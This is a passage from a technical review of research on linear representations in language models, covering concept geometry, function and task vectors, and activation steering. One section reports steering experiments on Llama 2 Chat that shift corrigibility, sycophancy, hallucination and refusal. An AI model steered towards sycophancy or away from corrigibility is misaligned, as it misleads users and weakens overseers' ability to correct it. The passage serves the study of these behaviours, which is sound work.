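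The French-to-Spanish reading direction separated hidden states for French Wikipedia text from those for Spanish Wikipedia text, but the male-to-female direction didn't. To test steering, Park and colleagues took contexts that LLaMA-2 completes with "king", such as "Long live the", and added increasing amounts of s_gender. "Queen" soon became the most likely next word, and "king" dropped out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word became "woman" instead. The odds of "King" against "king" didn't change, as the theory predicts for a separable concept.

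This is a much weaker test than steering in an earlier layer. Only a dot product follows the last hidden state, so adding s changes the log odds of "queen" against "king" by the same amount in every context. The experiment tests how the unembedding vectors are arranged, not whether the model uses the direction in its computation.

### How much of this evidence is new?

The paper's main text attributes 22 of the 27 concepts to BATS, the analogy set built for static embeddings, but according to the appendix, only 18 come from it. Those 18 concepts supply 398 of the 641 word pairs, or 62%. Park and colleagues generated another 228 pairs with ChatGPT-4 and took the remaining 15, which pair countries with their capitals, from an earlier study's list.

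The vectors come from a different kind of model, so agreement with the older results wasn't guaranteed. But the choice of relations isn't independent of those results, since 291 of the 398 BATS pairs are inflections, for which static embeddings already had the most regular offsets. The method also requires single-token words, which excludes "princess" because LLaMA-2 splits it in two. This left only 11 of the 50 male and female pairs in BATS and 5 of the 50 pairs with the prefix "un-".

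Static embeddings handled the lexicographic relations in BATS worst. The study includes only one of these, the relation between things and their parts, and it was the one relation that failed. The experiment shows that a modern transformer's output table also has regular offsets for word forms, but it provides little evidence about relations that were already difficult for word2vec. The translation pairs add more because they don't come from BATS and cover a contrast that the older tests left out.

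### Concepts without opposites

Many concepts have no counterfactual pairs. For example, no word differs from "cat" only in not naming an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines such a concept by the set of tokens it applies to. One concept is subordinate to another if its set lies inside the other's, as the set for "mammal" lies inside the set for "animal".

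The extension of the theory to categories requires that adding the vector for "animal" makes animals more likely without changing the odds of mammals against birds, or of dogs against cats. This is possible only if every animal token has the same dot product with that vector. This shared value sets the vector's length, whereas directions in the earlier theory had none. The vector for "mammal" is therefore the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular component. For example, "animal" could be (2, 0, 0), "mammal" (2, 1, 0) and "bird" (2, 0, 1). Mammals and birds then have a cosine similarity of 0.8 because both contain the animal component. The vectors for several categories of one kind form the corners of a polytope, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four.

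Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges word senses in a hierarchy. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its tokens. The remaining tokens had about the predicted dot product with the vector, and random tokens had a dot product near zero. On average, adding the plant-to-animal vector raised the log odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 and changed the log odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06. However, the second figure had a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds between individual reptile and mammal words often changed by a factor of three or more in either direction.

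### Would random vectors pass the same tests?

Soon after the hierarchy results appeared, Golechha and Schoots (2024), in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, ran the published code on categories of about a hundred unrelated words each. These nonsense categories looked perpendicular, as the animal categories had, and formed similar polytopes. Joy and sadness also looked perpendicular, though one might expect their directions to be opposite.

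Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues developed the objection later that year in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They obtained much the same pictures from an untrained unembedding matrix of random numbers. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.02 in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B, so almost any two unrelated vectors will look perpendicular. Polytopes are also unsurprising, because in so many dimensions a random point almost never falls inside the shape formed by a few others.

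Whitening strengthens the effect. Write g for the whitened vectors of k tokens, so that the sum of ggᵀ over all tokens is k times the n × n identity matrix. The squared dot products over all k² pairs then add up to nk². If the whitened vectors are equally long, their squared length is n and the average squared cosine is 1/n, the same as for random directions. This is true whatever the vectors were before whitening.

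When a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy then fits the theory. Golechha and colleagues imagine a vocabulary of six letters in which a, b and c are "bleggs", and a is a kind of blegg called a "lant". If the vector for "blegg" is the average of the three letters' vectors, it is perpendicular to the difference between "lant" and "blegg". (They use the sum instead, for which this relation fails.) Real vocabularies have more tokens than the model has dimensions, so the result holds only approximately, but it doesn't require a trained model.

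Park replied in the comments on the first post that the plot of joy and sadness hadn't used an estimated vector for joy. With both vectors estimated, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference of the two was 0.68, so sadness is not related to joy as a mammal is to an animal. This answers part of the objection but also confirms that the two emotions aren't opposites under this measure. According to the critics, Park and colleagues argued that some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely, so the two needn't be opposed. Golechha and Schoots still worried about steering, because moving away from sadness would not lead towards joy.

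A revised version of the hierarchy paper added two kinds of control. In one, a randomly chosen concept replaced the true parent, and the cosine that should be zero for a true parent was far from zero. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast trivial. If "mammal" and a random vector v are perpendicular and equally long, the difference mammal − v has a cosine of −0.71 with v simply because the difference includes −v.

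In the other, more informative control, Park and colleagues shuffled the token vectors, so that "mammal" might contain the vectors of "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and "animal" would contain those three and others. The predicted right angles still appeared, because the "mammal" set was still inside the "animal" set. But when they estimated parent and child from separately drawn samples of 70% of the tokens, the right angles remained only for the real vectors. The shuffled vectors gave cosines around −0.2, with a magnitude about nine times the standard deviation for random directions. The words in a real category therefore share a component that carries over from some members to others, unlike the words in a random set.

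That component needn't be an exact concept direction. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* describes a looser pattern in word2vec, in which the directions of greatest variation separate broad categories first, then narrower ones within them. Language models show the same pattern. Even without exactly perpendicular directions, it could produce much of the geometry that Park and colleagues found. It also links that geometry to static embeddings more directly than their theorems do.

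For concepts that aren't nested, near-perpendicular directions remain weak evidence of separability, since chance and whitening would both push the angles towards 90 degrees. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) examined 28 contrasts between two languages in three multilingual models and found them largely separable under the causal inner product. The contrasts that stayed dependent are more informative than the separable ones.

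### Only the last layer

The theorems, like those of Jiang and colleagues, apply only to the last hidden state. In earlier layers, the covariance of the unembedding vectors has no proven connection to the right measure of angle. Both papers acknowledge this, and the later one calls the geometry of internal layers an important open question.

Much of the research that relies on the linear representation hypothesis concerns those internal layers. Lee and colleagues point out that probes and steering for sentiment and toxic language work best in the middle layers and less well in later ones. Probes for the date of an event or the location of a place stop improving about halfway through the network. In a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello, probes identified whether a square held the current player's piece or the opponent's with 99% accuracy in a middle layer. These results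 may well be right, but the causal inner product doesn't explain them, and citing it as support claims more than the theorems prove.

The restriction to single-token words also excludes most of what researchers want to find or control. Sakata and colleagues turned to relation maps between layers partly because names such as "Babe Ruth" have several tokens. Golechha and colleagues note that no pair of tokens isolates truthfulness or sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Even a familiar pair can be ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" differ in first letter and playing-card rank as well as gender.

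### Why a probe is not a steering vector

The problem with coordinates goes beyond angles between concepts. Yao and colleagues argue that a probe and a displacement are different mathematical objects, although a computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length. A shopping list of quantities and a list of prices differ in a similar way. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives the total cost. Measuring one item in grams instead of kilograms makes its quantity a thousand times larger and its price per unit a thousand times smaller, so the total stays the same. The angle between the two lists changes with the units, so it has no meaning of its own.

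Hidden states behave like the quantities and probes like the prices. If we replace every hidden state h by Bh, a displacement v becomes Bv, but a probe w must become (B⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning probes into non-zero displacements holds in all coordinates. One first has to choose an inner product. In the four-word example, the reading direction for gender is (2, 0) and the steering direction is (2, −2), 45 degrees apart. In the new coordinates, both become (2, 0).

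Park and colleagues' theorems give an explicit rule for converting between probes and steering vectors, which depends on the assumptions behind M. They don't show that the two are the same thing. Researchers who use probe weights directly as a steering vector, or compare the two by cosine, have made a similar choice without stating it. Yao and colleagues also use this point to restate the dispute with Golechha and colleagues. Anyone who claims that concepts are perpendicular has to specify the inner product, and the question is then whether that inner product is informative about what the model learned.

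Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model's angles are facts about that model, since it has one particular set of weights, but they think anyone who generalises from those angles should first check that they recur when the model is trained again. The coordinates also matter more in some parts of a transformer than in others. Inside an attention head, many transformations can change the angles between the vectors that determine which tokens attend to each other without affecting the model's output.

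### Representing a concept and reading it

The same distinction arises in the ingredient view of hidden states. Garg and colleagues call features linearly represented if that view holds, with a vector aᵢ for each feature i, and linearly accessible if there are also probes bᵢ that recover how much of each feature is present. For accurate probes, we need

bᵢ · aᵢ ≈ 1 and bᵢ · aⱼ ≈ 0 for every other feature j

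The vectors aᵢ don't have to be perpendicular. Suppose a model represents "cat" by (1, 0) and "happy" by (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The probes (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" still separate them. A text with 3 units of "cat" and 2 of "happy" has the hidden state (5, 2), and the probes return 3 and 2.

In an extreme example from Garg and colleagues, cᵢ, p and q are perpendicular vectors of length one, with aᵢ = cᵢ + 3p and bᵢ = cᵢ + 3q. Any two feature vectors then have a cosine of 0.9, and each has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own probe, yet the probes make no errors. In practice there are more features than perpendicular directions, but nearly perpendicular ones give a similar result. Such arrangements need long vectors, because if the feature vectors and probes all have a length close to 1, different features have to be nearly perpendicular and each probe has to point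 almost the same way as its feature.

The condition on bᵢ and aⱼ has the same form as the one Park and colleagues derived for steering, s_gender · r_language = 0. In both cases, two concepts are separate when the vector that changes one is orthogonal to the vector that reads the other. The cosine between two steering vectors, whether high or near zero, therefore doesn't show whether the concepts are separate in the model. Testing this requires adding the vector for one concept and measuring the effect on the other.

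## Do function vectors and task vectors act like word offsets?

In 2023, three research groups found that a single vector inside a transformer can make it perform a task, such as naming the capital of a given country. All three worked with in-context learning, in which a model infers a rule from examples in its prompt. For example, after "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model writes "Yellow". One group called its result word2vec-style arithmetic, while another argued that its vectors can't be word offsets. Both descriptions fit the evidence, because the vectors act at different depths and rely to different degrees on later layers.

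### An update that turns a country into its capital

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tracked how a model's prediction changes from layer to layer. They used the logit lens, which multiplies a middle layer's hidden state by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the last layer, to show which words would score highest. They gave GPT-2 Medium (2019), which has 24 layers, one worked example and then asked for the capital of Poland. The top word was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onward. Larger models went through the same stages, with the switch about two-thirds of the way through the network.

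In GPT-2 Medium, the feed-forward network in layer 19 caused the switch by adding a vector o to the hidden state. To test whether o was specific to Poland, the researchers saved it and gave the model nonsense text such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which naturally continues with "China". When they replaced the outputs of the last six feed-forward networks with the saved vector, "Beijing" became the top word.

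Across all the countries, the vector moved the correct capital from about tenth place to third on average, and put it first in 21.3% of cases. A vector for capitalising words (brown, Brown) succeeded in 53.5% of cases and one for the past tense in 7.8%. Subtracting the capitalisation vector made words lower-case, as we would expect from an offset. The capital-city vector also raised accuracy on ordinary questions without a worked example from 5.6% to 33.0%. When it failed on the nonsense prompts, the top word was usually still the country. Static embeddings make the same error when the test allows words from the question as answers.

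The vector could work without containing anything about particular countries, as these invented scores show.

| Word | Score from the state for China | Added by the vector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Beijing | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Shanghai | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Warsaw | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Here the vector raises the score of every capital equally, and the hidden state already contains the link between China and Beijing. This would explain why the model sometimes named the wrong capital, such as Vienna for Armenia. It would also match the findings on word2vec, where the offsets from countries to capitals were similar mainly because they all led from the group of countries to the group of capitals.

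The method worked less well in GPT-J (2021), where the capitalisation vector was again effective but the other two had weak effects. Merullo and colleagues had chosen the layers for GPT-2 Medium by hand, so a better choice of layers might have helped in GPT-J. They also looked for the same stages in six more relations. When several subjects can share an answer, as with people and their nationalities, the subject never ranked first in the middle layers, although GPT-2 Medium named the right nationality 73% of the time. Noun plurals mostly lacked the pattern too, even though such inflections have the most regular offsets in word2vec.

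The feed-forward update also mattered much less when the model could copy the answer from its prompt. Removing 24 feed-forward parts from the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM (2022) lowered its accuracy by 73%, to almost nothing, when it had to capitalise the name of a colour, but by only 17% when it could copy the name unchanged. Word2vec-style arithmetic is therefore one of several ways these models answer such questions.

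### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a model condenses the examples in its prompt into one hidden state. For the task of naming a food's colour, they give the model some examples followed by a dummy query, "Plum →", and save the hidden state at the last arrow in a middle layer as the task vector. They then give the model only "Corn →" and replace the hidden state at the arrow in the same layer with the task vector. Since the vector comes from a prompt that asked about plums, it can't simply contain the answer for corn.

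Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 tasks with seven models, including LLaMA (2023) and GPT-J. With the task vector, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples. With neither examples nor a vector, accuracy was only 10–20%. The models usually followed the vector even when the prompt contained examples of a different task. When the examples showed past-tense verbs and the vector came from a task that required the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time.

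Unlike the 2013 method, which moves the vector for one word towards another, this procedure overwrites the state at the arrow with a task vector, so it is not vector arithmetic. At that layer the arrow's state contains nothing about corn, so the later layers have to get "corn" from the preceding token through attention and then compute its colour.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, isolated the attention heads that carry the task. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the model had no rule to infer. Then they replaced the output of one head with its average output on correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J they kept the ten heads, out of 448, with the largest average effect across tasks. The function vector for a task t is the sum

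v(t) = Σ āₕ(t)

where āₕ(t) is the average output of head h at the last token of correct prompts for that task. The researchers added this vector to the hidden state at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the network.

On six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French, function vectors raised accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 (2023). Adding the average of the whole hidden state instead raised GPT-J's accuracy only to 9.5%, so selecting the heads made a large difference. On 34 further tasks, function vectors brought GPT-J to 46.1% and Llama 2 to 74.2%. These figures count only questions that the model answers correctly after ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger.

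The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x, but with the antonym vector it did so 67.7% of the time. The French vector sometimes made the model continue in French after translating the word.

### Adding function vectors together

Todd and colleagues also tested whether tasks form parallelograms, as words do in the king and queen analogy. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model can copy the first item, copy the last, or name the capital of either. They computed

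last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

and checked whether the result made the model answer "Paris". The table compares these sums with vectors extracted directly from examples of the combined task. All figures are accuracies, this time on all questions.

| Task, applied to the last item | GPT-J, extracted | GPT-J, sum | Llama 2 70B, extracted | Llama 2 70B, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
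| Capital | 15% | 60% | 91% | 94% |
| Capitalise | 64% | 76% | 93% | 95% |
| Past tense | 18% | 29% | 93% | 94% |
| French | 16% | 6% | 13% | 17% |
| Antonym | 2% | 7% | 43% | 47% |

In Llama 2 70B, the sum did about as well as the extracted vector or better on all eight tasks the researchers combined this way. French translation failed with both vectors, so the addition wasn't the main problem there. The model translated 84% of the words correctly when given examples. Results didn't improve steadily with model size. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the extracted vector for capitals scored 73% and the sum only 37%.

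These sums are good evidence that the model can combine "which item" and "what to do with it" by addition. But like the original analogy test, they don't show that the parallelograms are exact, because accuracy measures whether the summed vector triggers the right task, not how close it is to the extracted vector.

### How one vector can cause different displacements

Although function vectors can be added together like word vectors, Todd and colleagues argue that a function vector isn't an offset between words. Antonyms are the clearest case, since no constant offset can map each of two words to the other. Nor can a constant offset map each day of the week to the next, because seven steps lead back to the starting day. Yet a single function vector for "next item" made GPT-J answer "Monday" for "Sunday", "January" for "December" and "a" for "z".

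One added vector can do this if later layers respond to it differently for different words. In an invented example, a hidden state (m, t) has a number m for temperature, with "hot" at 1 and "cold" at −1, and a number t that is 1 when the task is to give the opposite and 0 otherwise. A feed-forward layer then computes

m′ = m − 2 max(0, m + t − 1) + 2 max(0, t − m − 1)

| Word | State | After adding (0, 1) | m′ | Change in m |
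|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | −1 | −2 |
| cold | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) | 1 | +2 |

The layer leaves m unchanged when t is 0 and reverses its sign when t is 1. The added vector is the same for both words, but the displacements from input to output point in opposite directions.

The example also shows that antonyms count against only one sense of "linear". The instruction to give the opposite is a fixed vector that one can add to the state, although the relation between the words isn't an offset. Function vectors therefore support the ingredient claim for tasks, even when the displacement claim fails for the words.

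Function vectors have almost no effect when added beyond about two-thirds of the way through the network, which is further evidence that they depend on later computation. A word offset should still work in the last layers, because the residual stream would carry it straight to the unembedding. Merullo and colleagues saw the model switch from country to capital at about the same relative depth, and their updates work best after that point. The two results could therefore describe successive steps of one process, in which attention heads supply the task and feed-forward layers then add the answer, though none of these experiments traces the whole sequence.

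Todd and colleagues decoded the function vectors with the unembedding. The vector for capitals gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", while the antonym vector gave words such as "lesser" and "negate". They built new vectors that matched the top 100 decoded words and used them in place of the originals. Accuracy on antonyms fell from 48.2% to 4.8%, so raising the scores of those words isn't enough. Accuracy on capitals fell less, from 83.2% to 58.1%. Naming capitals seems closer to word arithmetic than most of the other tasks, possibly because making all capitals more likely helps.

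A second substitute, which matched the scores of all 50,000 tokens, usually did better than the first but still fell short of the original. This result is harder to interpret because 50,000 scores almost determine a vector of 4,096 entries, apart from its length. The shortfall may therefore come from a wrong length or an imperfect match rather than missing information.

### A theory of arithmetic in context

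Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, asked how training could produce the kind of arithmetic that Merullo and colleagues found. In their model, each task has a vector a, and each pair of related words has a vector b or −b that identifies the pair. The question word is 0.1a ± b plus noise, and the answer is a ± b plus noise. All the a and b vectors are perpendicular and equally long. For the task of naming capitals, with a along the first axis and b along the second, the words without noise could be:

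- Poland: (0.1, 1)
- Warsaw: (1, 1)
- China: (0.1, −1)
- Beijing: (1, −1)

If attention extracts a = (1, 0) from the examples in the prompt, the residual connection adds it to the question word's vector. "Poland" becomes (1.1, 1), which is nearest to "Warsaw", and "China" becomes (1.1, −1), which is nearest to "Beijing".

Bu and colleagues prove that a transformer with one attention layer can learn this by gradient descent if it trains on questions that name the task, such as "What is the capital of Poland?" With low enough noise and long enough prompts, its error on new prompts can become arbitrarily small. If it trains on bare pairs such as "Poland Warsaw" instead, attention also picks up the b vectors of the example words, which disturb the sum. In a simulation, the error stayed at around 20% when the model trained on pairs but fell to zero when it trained on questions.

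The theory explains how a model can learn to retrieve a task vector, but not why the words have a constant offset. In the example, the assumptions about the data make Warsaw − Poland and Beijing − China both equal (0.9, 0). The same assumptions prevent the model from representing antonyms in both directions. The assumption of perpendicular concepts draws on the hierarchy experiments of Park and colleagues, in which random vectors reproduced much of the observed geometry. Bu and colleagues limit their claims to single-token factual recall and note that the vector that produces capitals in GPT-2 doesn't exactly match the model's representation of "capital".

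### Extracting the rule from examples

Attention heads in a trained model can extract a rule in a more elaborate form. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gave Llama-3-8B (2024) five examples of adding the same constant k to a number, such as "4 → 7" and "20 → 23" for k = 3, followed by a new number. The model answered correctly 87% of the time.

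To find the heads responsible, they gave each of the 1,024 heads an adjustable weight and optimised the weights for accuracy, with a penalty that pushed most of them to zero. The remaining 33 heads produced function vectors with 85% accuracy on prompts without examples, while the top 33 heads by Todd and colleagues' method reached only 31%. A weak function vector may therefore mean that the researchers chose the wrong heads, not that the model lacks a function vector for the task.

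Most of the information about k came from three heads. When the other 30 contributed only their average over all values of k, accuracy was still 79%. When Hu and colleagues replaced the three heads' outputs with such averages in ordinary prompts with examples, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. Doing the same to three heads chosen at random from the other 30 usually had almost no effect.

Each head extracts a signal from every example x → y, mainly at the token for y. The signal points most strongly towards the vector for k = y − x, even when the five examples in a prompt have different values of k. A head's output is a weighted sum of these signals, which fits the conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples. The signals' errors tend to be negatively correlated, so the model isn't simply averaging independent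 estimates. This suggests that signals from later examples correct errors in earlier ones.

A signal that encodes y − x represents the difference between two numbers, whereas a word offset is the difference between two vectors. Within each head, six dimensions contain 97% of the variation between values of k. Four represent the last digit of k in a repeating pattern, and two represent its approximate size. If the model represents x in a similar repeating pattern, like positions on a dial numbered from 0 to 9, then adding 3 always turns the dial by the same angle. But the straight line from 4 to 7 points in a different direction from the line from 9 to 2 (the last digit of 12), so the displacement for the same k would depend on the starting number.

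### Steering towards answers that the logit lens misses

If a function vector contains a task instead of an answer, it could work even where the hidden states don't yet reveal the answer. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested this with 12 tasks and six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf's vectors were differences in means, calculated as the average hidden state after prompts with examples minus the average after prompts without them. (An earlier test of function vectors on 36 models had found large differences in reliability between model families.)

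Nadaf compared how often steering produced the right answer with how often the logit lens, applied to the unsteered model, ranked that answer among its top ten tokens at any layer. Both rates exceeded 10% in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model. Only steering exceeded 10% in ten others, and only the logit lens did in three. One of the largest gaps was in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B (2024), where steering produced the right capital 88% of the time but the logit lens found it in at most 5.6% of cases.

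Rescaling and shifting the states at each layer before decoding them closed only one of 14 gaps. A small non-linear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten combinations where the logit lens had failed. None of the methods Nadaf tried recovered it in the other five.

Part of the gap may come from how Nadaf scored the answers. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the output, which for capitals could be five tokens long, whereas the logit lens was scored only on the prediction for the next token. Even after steering, the lens reading for capitals in Llama-3.1-8B reached only 7.8%. The last layer's reading is the model's actual prediction, so many of the successful answers probably began with some other token. The scoring is even more lenient for the task of giving a word's first letter, where the gap was largest, because an output that repeats the word also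 contains its first letter.

The remaining gaps are still unexplained, but they don't show that the task lacks a linear representation. The lens tests whether "Paris" can be read from the vector, while the vector may instead make the model look up a capital. Hendel and colleagues found that task vectors from different examples of one task clustered separately from those of other tasks, so information about the task can be easy to find in a state that doesn't yet contain the answer. The steering vectors also worked best in early layers, mostly between layers 2 and 8 in Llama, while answers became readable only near the end, which leaves more than 20 layers in which the model can carry out the task.

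Nadaf also extracted vectors for the same task from differently worded prompts and tested whether each worked on the other wordings. The task alone accounted for 40–59% of the variation in accuracy, and adding the cosine similarity between the two vectors explained at most another 1.1 percentage points. Researchers looked for parallel word offsets, but how parallel two function vectors are barely helps predict whether they will have the same effect.

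## What does steering show about how a concept is represented?

Function vectors make a model perform a task. Researchers use much the same operation to change the tone or character of what a model writes, for instance to make it more positive, more formal or less eager to agree. They add a vector v to the hidden states at one layer while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength. If the text becomes more positive, one might conclude that v is how the model represents positive sentiment. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) drew roughly that conclusion in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They consider steering stronger evidence for linear features than probing, because a probe only shows that information can be read from a hidden state, whereas steering shows that the model uses it.

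### Computing a steering vector by subtraction

Activation addition, a method from Turner and colleagues, needs only two prompts to make a steering vector. They ran GPT-2-XL (2019) on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the hidden states at one layer, and subtracted one set from the other. The unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but when they added the vector, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

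The love-minus-hate vector also changed the sentiment of film review continuations. LLaMA-3-8B (2024) continued 41.7% of negative reviews in a positive tone without steering and 66.9% with it. In the other direction, the share of positive reviews with a negative continuation rose from 13.8% to 26.8%. The steered text was less fluent. The choice of contrast also mattered, because in one example the vector for "Love" had no visible effect without subtracting "Hate".

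Two words differ in more than sentiment, so a vector from a single pair contains a good deal of noise. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced it by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. With a⁺ and a⁻ for the hidden states at the two letters, the steering vector is

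v = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

This is a difference in means, since the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages. The table gives results for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat (2023). Each figure is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, over 50 new questions. The last column shows the effect of a written instruction to behave that way, without steering. (Corrigibility is willingness to let people change the model.)

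| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | Instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Subtracting the sycophancy vector also slightly improved the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues subtracted hidden states for prompts without an instruction from those for prompts with it, and used the difference to control the output's format and length.

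All these methods resemble the king and queen analogy. They subtract the vectors of two contrasting inputs, which cancels whatever the inputs share, and add the difference to another vector. They also assume that the same displacement works from every starting point. But a steering experiment, like the concept swaps in Claude, checks only what the model writes afterwards. A vector can therefore produce the intended output even if the steered state h + αv doesn't resemble any state the model would reach by reading a positive text.

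Turner and colleagues tested whether a steering vector is more than a difference between word embeddings. They subtracted the input embedding of "Calm" from that of "Anger" and added the result at layer 20 of GPT-2-XL. The completions became barely angrier, if at all, whereas the difference between the hidden states at layer 20 had a strong effect. The difference between the hidden states just before layer 2 had an intermediate effect. Early hidden states have much smaller norms than later ones, which may explain part of the contrast, and the researchers judged the completions by reading samples. Still, the layers between the input embeddings and layer 20 seem to add most of what makes the vector work at layer 20.

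### How reliable steering is

The average effect of steering can hide large differences between inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied the method of Panickssery and colleagues to 40 datasets, most of them about a single trait or opinion, in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they took the score of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the score of the other answer, and measured how this difference changed as α went from −1.5 to 1.5. For several behaviours, adding the vector reduced the difference on almost half of the questions, the opposite of the intended effect. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same reversal on about a third of all questions in Llama-2-7b-Chat, ranging from 3% to 50% across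 datasets.

Multiple-choice questions are a hard test for a constant vector. Adding v to the last hidden state would change the score of "A" relative to "B" by the same amount for every question. Because the researchers randomised the letters, this would help on about half the questions and hurt equally on the rest. Adding a vector in a middle layer can do better only because later layers convert it into a higher score for "A" on some questions and for "B" on others. So when steering works here, its effect on the output depends on the context, as it did for the antonym function vector.

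Tan and colleagues found that steering is often biased towards one answer letter. The model was easier to steer towards "B" on a dataset about corrigibility and towards "A" on one about self-awareness, although both letters were equally common in the data used to build the vectors. Suppose a vector raises the score of the intended answer by 1 on every question, but also raises "B" relative to "A" by 2. The intended answer then gains 3 points on the other answer when it is "B" and loses 1 when it is "A". If each letter is the intended answer equally often, the average effect is positive even though steering moves half of the questions the wrong way. In some datasets, the letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation in steering's effect between questions, while in others most of it remained unexplained.

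Steering vectors usually still worked when Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, but their effects were weaker on average, especially in Qwen. The vectors transferred best between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a drawback because people mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show.

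Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger effects and moved fewer questions the wrong way for behaviours where the pairs' differences aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻ had high cosine similarity with the steering vector. Steering also worked better for behaviours where the two groups of hidden states, projected onto the line through their means, were far apart relative to their spread.

These results are some of the best evidence that steering success reflects how a model represents a behaviour. The similarities test for a shared displacement, much as the offset concentration score does for words, and the separation on the line tests whether a linear probe could work. If steering only exploited quirks of the later layers, we would have little reason to expect it to work best where the differences share a direction and the classes separate. However, the evidence is a correlation across 36 multiple-choice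 datasets in one model from 2023, and a low similarity is hard to interpret. If the differences of two pairs are (1, 3) and (1, −3), where the first number measures the behaviour and the second comes from the answer letter, their mean is (1, 0). Each difference has a cosine of only 0.32 with that mean, although both contain the same amount of the behaviour.

### Steering against prompting

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark based on Google's Gemma 2 models, compared steering with prompting and finetuning across hundreds of concepts. Prompting was best at getting a concept into the output while keeping the answer useful and fluent, and finetuning came second. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for a separate task, detecting whether a text contains a concept. A direction can therefore work well for reading a concept but much less well for producing it, which fits the distinction Park and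 colleagues drew between reading and steering directions. Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to represent each hidden state using a few of many thousands of directions, did poorly on both tasks.

Later work has improved on the steering methods in that comparison. Hewitt cites results from 2024 and 2025 in which vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than differences in means while preserving the quality of the text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, steered without training any vectors. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, and they found that these vectors steer about as well as trained ones.

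The ranking also depends on the task. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries. Steering gave more control than prompting, but strong steering made the summaries worse. Panickssery and colleagues had likewise limited the strength of their vectors because larger values made the text worse.

These rankings don't establish what a vector represents. A written instruction can steer a model better than any vector, but that doesn't make the instruction the model's representation of the concept.

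### Why later layers don't respond linearly

The residual stream seems to offer a reason to expect linear behaviour, since each layer only adds to it. Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, explains why this doesn't follow. Write h₀ for the input embedding and Fⱼ for the attention or feed-forward part that makes the j-th addition. Leaving out the other token positions, the final state is

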